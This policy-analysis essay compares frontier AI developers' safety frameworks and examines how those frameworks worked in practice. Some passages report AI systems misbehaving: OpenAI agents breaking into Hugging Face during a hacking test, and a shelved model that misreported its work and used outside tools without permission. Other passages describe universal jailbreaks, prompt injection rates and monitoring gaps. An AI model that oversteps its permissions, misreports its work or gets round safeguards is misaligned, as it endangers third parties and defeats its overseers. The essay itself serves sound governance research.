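Stelling and colleagues found earlier cases of commitments becoming weaker or vaguer between versions without a clear justification. A company sometimes has good reason to drop a commitment, for instance because it has learned that a test doesn't work. But unless the company publishes a list of changes with reasons, outsiders can rarely tell whether it had a good reason or was relaxing an inconvenient rule. Anthropic publishes such a list. Its entry for the February 2026 rewrite is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate explanation.

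### The same model under three cyber rules

Structural comparisons, such as those by METR and by Ziosi and colleagues (2025), identify elements that the frameworks share. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on both but examines what would trigger each threshold. Its comparison of the cybersecurity rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic shows that rules under the same heading can have very different triggers.

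OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The "Critical" threshold, which Astra reached, requires much greater skill against well-protected systems.

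A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if attackers who had it would get enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but said the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the category without defining either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists later changes to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but none for cyber.

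To see how these rules can diverge, it helps to write expected harm as Anterola and colleagues do:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Consider a hypothetical model that can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended company. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 such attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. With the model, they make 3,000 attempts a year and 5% succeed, so the expected harm rises by $130 million to $150 million.

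The model is High under OpenAI's framework because it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, regardless of the number of criminals or the size of the losses. Its classification under Google DeepMind's framework depends on whether $130 million counts as "severe". If the threshold were $1 billion a year, the model would fall well below it. But if the typical victim lost $10 million instead of $1 million, the added harm would be $1.3 billion and the model would cross the threshold with no change in its abilities. Neither figure would trigger anything under Anthropic's policy.

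A developer can test what a model is able to do before releasing it, but the test does not show how much damage people will do with it. Expected harm is closer to what a regulator cares about, but calculating it requires estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they will succeed and whom they will attack. Two careful analysts could easily produce estimates of expected harm that differ by a factor of ten.

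Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same level of harm, so a common minimum standard is achievable at that level. They find no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, nobody could use the other two companies' frameworks to check whether Gemini or Claude had reached the same level.

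Anterola and colleagues propose using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network as a common minimum for cyber risk. No model released before 2026 had completed it. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Anthropic's Mythos Preview six times. Under the proposal, stronger safeguards would become necessary once a model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero. The amount of computing power would be fixed, because models get further when they have more.

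They would require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result does not depend on one lucky attempt. But the lower end of the interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson) is above zero whenever there is at least one success, so a single completion would still be enough. The rule can also miss a dangerous model, because one with a true completion rate of 5% would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

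They also estimate that to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to restrict access to a model until exposure was about 1.5% of what it would be under public access. This implies that making the model public would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. They present the figure as an illustration because many of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they start from a global estimate of cybercrime costs that runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to propose a number.

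Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that safeguards on the company's widely available models block most cyber work, with fewer restrictions for security professionals it has vetted. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company postponed a model to strengthen its protections against hacking. Someone who read only the three policies might instead expect Anthropic to have the weakest protections.

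A developer can have strict safeguards without a written threshold, or apply a strict written threshold leniently. Without a written threshold, however, outsiders cannot predict what the developer will do or judge afterwards whether it kept its word. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, so there is less to enforce when a framework contains fewer specific promises.

### Safeguards and the people who decide

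The frameworks also differ in how much they specify in advance. For models that could help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous material. It also promises rewards for people who find ways round them. Google may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level, because it can't always anticipate what will be appropriate. Google's approach may stay suitable for longer, but until the safeguards exist it is harder to check than Anthropic's.

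OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives its chief executive a great deal of power over safety decisions. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the framework's provisions by how strongly they push people towards an action, from allowing it to requiring it. The chief executive or a designated deputy can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, appoint its members and make decisions without it, subject to the board committee's oversight.

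Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluations but demands none, partly because a document cannot force anyone to act. That would be true of any company's policy, so this finding doesn't help compare OpenAI with other developers. They also point out that the framework does not prioritize 21 of the 24 categories in a database of AI risks. But those categories include environmental harm and growing inequality, which a company would be expected to cover in other policies rather than in one on sudden catastrophes. Their findings about the chief executive's powers are more useful for comparison, because other companies could have arranged those powers differently.

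Anthropic's governance arrangements are somewhat different. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions about developing and releasing models. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Otherwise, an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating research and its public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's 2025 arrangements 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, a measure on which the median company scored zero.

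A regulator could use these differences to draw up a list of options. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives an outside evaluator a veto over releases, so comparing their frameworks would not help predict the effects of a law that did.

### Where the common wording comes from

The frameworks have similar headings partly because the people who write them read each other's work. A footnote in Google's framework lists the documents that informed it, including updates from Anthropic and OpenAI, METR's collection of policies, British government guidance and reports by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large American technology companies founded in 2023. According to Coggins and colleagues, OpenAI credits Meta's framework for the criteria it uses to choose which risks to track.

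Diplomacy also contributed to the convergence. At Seoul, companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled the following year, to at least twelve (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*). Some of those companies would probably have written frameworks anyway, but many were fulfilling the same promise and had several published examples available to them.

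METR has influenced the frameworks as well as surveying them. The five components it recommended in 2023 all have counterparts among the nine elements in its later count. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), released in August, is a sample policy that anyone may reuse, written for an imaginary developer. It draws mainly on the European Code of Practice and, to a lesser extent, on METR's survey of existing frameworks. METR had already counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, so the sample can't explain why those had so much in common. But it could make future frameworks more alike, and someone surveying them later might mistake METR's influence for independent agreement.

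Legal requirements are pushing in the same direction, but anyone who reads only the voluntary frameworks may miss this because Anthropic, like OpenAI, handles such requirements in separate documents. Anthropic does this to keep its main policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

Shared sources do not prove that anyone copied a particular clause. Two companies that consult the same biologists may decide independently to worry about undergraduates who have instructions for making something dangerous. But the distinction matters little for the testbed claim, because whether one company copied the other or both followed the same adviser, they did not reach the idea through separate experience.

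The substance of the frameworks has converged much less than their headings. Most developers that have thresholds for biological weapons ask whether a model gives people extra help, but they measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for entirely new kinds of weapon, uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model exactly as helpful as the best systems of 2023 would therefore add nothing by Anthropic's measure, but could add a good deal by the other two.

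For automated AI research, unlike for biology, Anterola and colleagues were able to propose an operational standard. It is a common threshold based on the rate of progress, and they think it already covers what all three companies have written. Anthropic would consider its own threshold crossed if AI could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

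### When one developer's safeguards depend on another's

Some clauses tie a developer's safeguards directly to its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic has three:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
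- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic adds that it may pause in other circumstances too.

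Google considers competitors when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own probably adds little risk. It may also consider a model's weights adequately protected if they are at least as secure as those of other companies' comparable models. OpenAI uses a similar idea of "marginal risk", and Coggins and colleagues read its framework as giving the chief executive more room to release dangerous models if competitors have already done so.

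There is a sensible argument for such clauses: if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second company may prevent very little harm by refusing the same requests. But Stelling and colleagues point out that standards could slip everywhere at once. If two developers each promised only to match the other, they could settle at any common level, high or low, and neither policy would give its developer a reason to move first. Anthropic's promise to adopt better safeguards raises standards, while Google's reasoning about other public models can lower them.

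These clauses also create interference, which a fair comparison has to exclude. Google DeepMind, for example, might require strong safeguards in a year when its competitors are careful and weaker ones when they aren't, without changing its framework. A regulator who compared the two years to judge how well the framework works would then be measuring the competitors' behavior as much as the framework's effect. Likewise, if Anthropic quickly adopts a safeguard that works well elsewhere, its customers are safer, but regulators have one fewer company without the safeguard to compare with those that have it.

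### How many independent trials are there?

Twelve developers with related policies provide less information than twelve that wrote their policies independently. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much less.

Suppose that someone could measure the same safety outcome at n developers, that the outcomes vary by the same amount at each, and that every pair of outcomes has the same correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that the outcomes are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. If σ² is the variance of a single outcome, then

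variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent developers, the variance of the average would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent developers that would provide an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With twelve developers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 12 / 6.5, or about 1.8. With a correlation of 0.1 it would be 5.7, and with 0.9 only 1.1. Adding more developers would barely raise the effective number at a correlation of 0.5, because it can never exceed 2.

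The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation, and comparing texts would not reveal it, because it is a correlation between outcomes. Two companies with nearly identical policies could have quite different results if one enforces its policy badly. Facing the same hackers and training models in similar ways could also lead to similar results at companies whose policies differ. But common sources and clauses about competitors are good reasons to expect a correlation well above zero.

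A supporter of the testbed claim could fairly reply that the formula applies to estimating an average, such as how safe developers with frameworks are in general. A regulator comparing designs needs to estimate the difference between two developers, and similarity makes that estimate more precise. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − r). At a correlation of 0.5, this is σ², half of what it would be for two unrelated companies, because whatever affects both equally cancels out. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with similar states for much the same reason. A shared structure also makes it easier to find corresponding clauses in two frameworks and see where they differ.

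The reply works only if companies differ in few enough ways, and Stelling and colleagues scored 65 criteria, far more than there are developers to compare. Similarity also doesn't reduce selection bias, and, as in Callander and Harstad's model, it leaves very different designs untested.

Gaps that the frameworks share are the hardest to learn about. Most developers scored close to zero on having a process for finding dangers that nobody has yet listed. If such a danger led to a catastrophe, regulators could compare these developers with hardly any that had a well-developed process.

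## What companies' experience of applying their frameworks shows

To find out how a written rule works in practice, a regulator has to look at what the developer did once the rule applied. Anthropic has given the fullest account, because it followed one set of rules for more than two years and then had to explain why it was replacing them.

### Anthropic's stricter safeguards

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that might help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. Its safeguards combined classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, with better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not yet know what safeguards more capable models would need.

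Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its newest model was low, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. In the post announcing its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that ASL-3 was feasible "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but it gave no figure for those costs.

According to Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with complaints about blocked requests, decided which customers should have exemptions, and made sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same classifiers. Many of them worked in different departments and had other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy,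 because everyone knew the company had publicly set this goal. Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the standard. When someone later proposed a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update.

This is good evidence of feasibility, and a regulator could use it to estimate how many parts of a company a similar rule would affect. The claim about what Anthropic would otherwise have done is harder to assess. In June 2025, OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards as its models approached its own threshold for biology. The timing suggests that the models' growing ability may have mattered as much as Anthropic's particular policy. But OpenAI had a framework too, so its behaviour doesn't show what a company without one would have done.

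Karnofsky is unsure whether the protection against misuse was worth the effort, and has more doubts about the work on security. Much of that work went into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's network, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the work drew attention away from many duller improvements that would have protected Anthropic against a wider range of attacks.

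Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it did not cover such employees. Karnofsky thinks the company probably met the easier interpretation even without the new limits on data, and that meeting the harder one was unrealistic in the time available. A regulator who hears that a developer has "met ASL-3 security" would need to ask which interpretation the developer is using.

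### When a model is neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous

Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments and competitors to act. When a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and show them its evidence. But Anthropic found the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the models were safe, but passing did not show that they were dangerous either.

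A made-up example shows how a test can become uninformative in this way. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones pass a quick test, and that an evaluator starts with a 20% suspicion that a model is dangerous. If the model fails, the probability falls to about 6%:

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.06

If it passes, the probability rises only to about 23%:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.23

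The results of such tests were reassuring while models were failing them, but once nearly every new model passes, evaluators learn little from the result. Slower studies can be more informative, but Anthropic reports that even an extensive laboratory trial left the answer unclear, and that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

Anthropic could not show that its model was safe, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. This made sense for a company that could afford them, but one company's uncertainty about its own model is a weak argument for making a competitor spend the same money. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

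The ambiguity also makes it harder to compare developers. Two companies with equally capable models and identical thresholds could declare them crossed many months apart because one tolerates more doubt. Anyone comparing the dates would then learn more about the companies' caution than about their models.

### Pressure not to declare a crossing

The next thresholds, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were more troubling for Anthropic, whose leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching them within two years. The policy said little about these levels, but people generally understood it to require protecting the weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the strictest of RAND's security levels was "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years,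 or slowing it almost as much.

Declaring that a model had crossed such a threshold could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements, but says he felt it.

The more a developer has to give up when a model crosses a threshold, the more reason it has to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Campbell expected this problem with any statistic that people use to judge officials, but here the company's own rule creates it. A strict framework could then produce fewer declared crossings than a lenient one, even if the models were identical. A law with the same consequences would have the same weakness if it let the developer decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

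Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The goal of blocking misuse was both, and the companies' staff met it. The security standard was either unambitious or unrealistic, depending on who was reading it. ASL-4 was so far from achievable that staff could only work on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope for more time.

All these goals belonged to the same company, so differences between companies cannot explain the contrast. But the goals differed in more than how achievable they were. The work on misuse was also more urgent and much better defined than ASL-4, and either difference could explain why it went better.

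### A lesson or a broken promise?

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed an implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. The fullest independent analysis is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They point out that the promise had always had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor racing towards global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections.

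The rewrite therefore changed Anthropic's starting point more than it changed what the company could do. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements for future models, which it could relax if competitors were careless, and now begins with weaker ones, which it strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. ASL-3 stayed in force, but protection against theft by states became a recommendation for the whole industry. So did a detailed argument that the risks from automated AI research were under control, which Anthropic had previously promised to produce once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher.

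In return, Anthropic promised to report regularly on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally, and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't honour, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think dropping the promise to pause makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. In their view, a pause would have been a credible warning to others, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk but defends a release would attract less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

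Some critics object to calling this a lesson. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly rebuked someone for finding the conditions for a pause unclear, and quoted the policy's sentence committing the company to one. Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. In these critics' view, the company gained trust and recruits from a promise, then withdrew it before keeping it required sacrifices.

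The two accounts are compatible, because a badly designed rule can still be a promise. Habryka himself considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company to face consequences for breaking its word.

The timing makes it harder to present the rewrite as the result of a trial. Karnofsky began pushing for it in February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. He had been advising the company on its policy for some months, so he had seen some of the difficulties. But the long uncertainty after the activation cannot have been his original reason, even if it strengthened the case.

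Anthropic also dropped the promise before anything had triggered it, so nobody found out how damaging a long pause would have been, whether competitors would have overtaken the company, or whether governments would have taken notice. Anthropic and Karnofsky have made reasonable predictions, but a regulator should not treat them as findings. The episode is better evidence of how firm such commitments are, because Anthropic was able to revise a promise it had considered very important when the drawbacks of keeping it looked too great.

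### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

When Karnofsky defended the rewrite, he predicted that no leading company would pause or slow development significantly because of such a policy. Six months later, OpenAI stopped some of its most important work. This contradicts his prediction only if such a policy caused the stoppage.

The framework seems to have caused at least part of OpenAI's response, because the company restricted work on Astra the day after concluding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. But OpenAI's AI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved.

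OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks, which it says was a response to the break-in. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. These decisions might have been much the same without a Critical threshold.

The effects of the framework and the break-in are easier to separate in the rules on monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring when it trains or tests models with tools, if they are at least as capable as its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule applies whether or not a model has reached Critical. Once OpenAI thought Astra might have reached Critical, it extended the monitoring to every use of that model with tools. The extension can reasonably be credited to the framework, but the general rule is probably due more to the break-in.

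The break-in also exposed a weakness in the framework's design. OpenAI required safeguards during development only for Critical models, but a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A regulator can learn from this case alone that a rule that takes effect only at release does not cover harm during development.

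### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at completing long tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

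It is unclear whether this bar came from the Preparedness Framework. The framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities, and a model does not cross one by misreporting its work. The framework may still have applied indirectly. When OpenAI classified the first Astra as Critical, it concluded that it had to guard against harmful actions by the model itself as well as by its users, which required a very high standard of alignment. If GPT-6.1 was also Critical, its poor results could have ruled out a release under the framework. But Jain's stated reasons were that the model was less reliable than its predecessor in these respects and not reliable enough to release.

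OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, according to its safety overview for Astra. On the day of the GPT-6.1 news, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and noted that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's practice had therefore probably moved ahead of its written policy, and the framework was probably not the main cause of this decision.

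Other pressures may have contributed. In mid-September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described resignations, public warnings from former researchers, and chief executive Sam Altman's talk of a joint pause with competitors. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company in that position might be more willing to skip a release, whatever its policy required.

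The decision still shows that a leading developer can cancel a nearly finished model because of its own safety tests. It is unclear how much harm this prevented, because the model was never released to the public. It is also hard to judge how much OpenAI gave up commercially, since it expected its next models to be more capable anyway.

### The record of weakened commitments

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, considers such voluntary restraint unreliable. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has "walked back or worked around" its own commitments over the past two years. ARI does not list the instances there, so readers have to check each part of the charge against the companies' own documents.

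For Anthropic, the rewrite of February 2026 clearly supports it.

The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described that year's revision as strengthening the requirements for safeguards, and the changes of August 2026 added new ones. Critics can point to the provisions that let the company relax safeguards in light of what competitors have released, but OpenAI did not cite those provisions in any of the decisions described above.

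Google DeepMind's latest revision, by contrast, added warning levels, although the framework's clauses about competitors leave room for lower standards. Showing that Google had worked around its commitments would require identifying a decision about a particular model that departed from the policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, includes Google among four companies whose self-set rules are breaking down, and blames a system in which companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance. That is a plausible reason to expect departures, but the texts of Google's framework cannot confirm that one took place.

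A count of retreats would be a poor measure of safety. A developer that promises more, such as a pause, has more to retreat from, and one that publishes every change makes its retreats easier to find. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute nevertheless ranked Anthropic first, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C.

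### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Medical researchers distinguish between the treatment they assign to patients and the treatment patients receive. A patient assigned a daily pill may take it only twice a week, while someone in the comparison group may buy the same pill privately. Researchers who ignore this may conclude that a good drug barely works.

Safety frameworks have the same problem. A developer might have 1,000 risky training runs a year, 10 of which would cause an incident if nobody monitored them. If monitoring stops 80% of these incidents, monitoring every run would leave 2. But if the company's policy requires this and staff monitor only 600 runs, they will cover 6 of the dangerous ones, assuming these are spread evenly, and stop 4.8 incidents. The company would then have 5.2 incidents, and an outsider who believed that it had followed its policy would conclude that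 monitoring stops only 48% of incidents.

How effective monitoring appears depends on which runs the company leaves out. Staff will probably skip those that look safest, and they may be wrong. If 8 of the 10 dangerous runs are among the 400 unmonitored ones, monitoring stops only 1.6 incidents and appears to be 16% effective. OpenAI made a similar mistake before the Hugging Face break-in. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and misjudged the model that got out. Comparing monitored with unmonitored runs would not solve the problem, because the company chose which runs to monitor.

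Regulators would often want to know what effect a law would have given that companies will not follow it perfectly. Medical researchers can answer a similar question about prescribing a drug by comparing everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the alternative, whether or not they took what they were given. But this comparison is fair only if the researchers assign treatments at random, whereas each AI developer writes its own framework, can change it halfway through, and reports on how well it worked.

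Some developers also adopt measures that their frameworks do not require, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity. A study that looked only at its framework could wrongly class it as a company without cyber safeguards. The relevant policy can also be hard to find. OpenAI describes its practices across two documents, the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second to meet legal requirements, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

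Outside checks help, but they cover only part of how a company applies its framework. Williams and Freund note that a third party reviews every year whether Anthropic has complied with its main procedural commitments. Such a reviewer could establish that the company published a report on time, but Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version.

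### Comparing a company with its earlier self

The best available counterfactual for a developer is probably the same developer before it changed its policy. The comparison keeps many things roughly constant, such as the company's culture, leaders and customers, and therefore removes much of the selection bias that affects comparisons between companies. But it introduces a different problem, because other things change over time as well:

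| Change | What else changed around that time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 2025 | Anthropic's models become more capable; OpenAI strengthens its biological safeguards a month later |
| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | Anthropic introduces regular risk reports; in June the US government restricts its Mythos-class models |
| OpenAI tightens its controls, August 2026 | OpenAI responds to the Hugging Face break-in and expands monitoring; two months earlier the government had asked it to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily |

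If Anthropic had fewer serious incidents in the second half of 2026 than a year earlier, that would not show that dropping the implied promise to pause was harmless. The government's restrictions, which ARI describes as effectively a licensing scheme, could have prevented incidents that the weaker policy would otherwise have allowed.

OpenAI tightened its controls after an unusually bad episode, as Connecticut did when it cracked down on speeding. The company also began monitoring much more of its work, so recorded incidents could rise, as recorded thefts did in Chicago.

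A single comparison of models before and after a company tightens its controls can be misleading. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra attracted roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tighter controls may not explain the difference, because less than four weeks later OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, which had become less honest and less willing to stay within its instructions, although the company had not announced any loosening of its controls. Models' behaviour can evidently change a good deal from one version to the next for reasons unrelated to policy.

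Comparing the company with a second one over the same period would help, as comparing Connecticut with four other states did. But in 2026 the government restricted the two companies' models in different ways, and either company may have responded to the other's safeguards or incidents.

### What regulators can use

Despite these problems, regulators can still learn what a measure costs. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, with large differences between types of work. Constantin describes this as a fifth of the machine, which overstates it because the estimate covers only the monitored work. If that work accounted for 30% of a company's computing, for example, the monitoring would add 6% to the total. A regulator would need to know this share, which would differ between companies, before estimating the cost of a similar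 rule. OpenAI also reports great cost and delays from its stricter security, but gives no total.

Anthropic's phrase "reasonable costs" is less informative, but the company's experience shows which burdens a regulator should ask about, including false alarms, exemptions and staff time in other departments.

Regulators can also use these cases when drafting rules. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted when they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability, so a law that required proof of danger would have required action later than the companies chose to take it. If a law requires action whenever a developer cannot show that a model is safe, it has to specify how strong the evidence must be, or the most confident developer will face the fewest obligations. A security standard should name the attackers it is meant to stop and state whether they include employees. A rule about dangerous models should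 state whether it applies from the start of training or only from release.

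## What tests of models and safeguards can measure

It is hard to separate the effect of a company's policy from everything else that happened there. A controlled test avoids much of this problem because the tester decides what changes. For example, testers can have the same experts attack two developers' safeguards, or randomly choose who gets to use an AI model. These tests are the closest thing regulators have to data on outcomes, though they don't measure how often catastrophes happen.

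### How long safeguards hold out against experts

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", which makes a model answer a wide range of forbidden requests about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they have found one for every system whose safeguards they tested.

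The more useful measure is therefore how much effort an attack takes. One system's safeguards failed after 10 minutes of an expert's time, because the expert could still exploit a publicly known weakness. Another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. Both tests covered biological misuse, and the two attacks worked about equally well once the experts had found them.

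A single test of each system leaves some room for luck. Suppose that an attacker is equally likely to succeed in any minute of trying, and that two systems are in fact equally hard to break. The chance that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + k)

Luck alone would produce a fortyfold gap about 2% of the time, so it is an unlikely explanation for one. It would produce a fourfold gap 20% of the time, so a regulator should not draw strong conclusions from a gap of that size.

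Even a real gap may not reflect a difference between developers. The institute does not name the two systems, which could be earlier and later products of one company. In a more useful comparison, the institute tested two very recent models from different providers on biological misuse and again found that one needed far more expert time than the other. This comparison is reasonably fair because the type of request was the same and the models came out at around the same time.

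The institute thinks such gaps mostly reflect how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they choose to protect best. More capable models are not necessarily more resistant to attack. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

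The attackers faced all of each product's safeguards together, including its training to refuse and any monitoring. Their results therefore cannot show how much any one safeguard contributed, or whether the developer adopted it because of its framework.

Comparing different kinds of misuse within a single model comes closer to testing the influence of frameworks, because it rules out differences between companies. The institute found that the same model's safeguards took much longer to break for biological misuse than for other kinds. Frameworks might explain this, since several developers strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. But the institute also suggests that some kinds of misuse are easier to block because they overlap less with legitimate work. A company can block those strictly without annoying many customers, whatever its framework requires.

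Comparisons also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reported developers' own figures for prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get round safeguards. Attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success (1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.07). A developer that measured single tries could then truthfully report that its safeguards stop about 93% of attacks, while another with identical safeguards that allowed ten tries could report that they fail about half the time.

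### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The institute found open-weight models, which anyone can download, particularly hard to protect. Users can switch off the monitoring and cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. A developer that wants to publish its weights can instead try to keep the model from learning dangerous skills.

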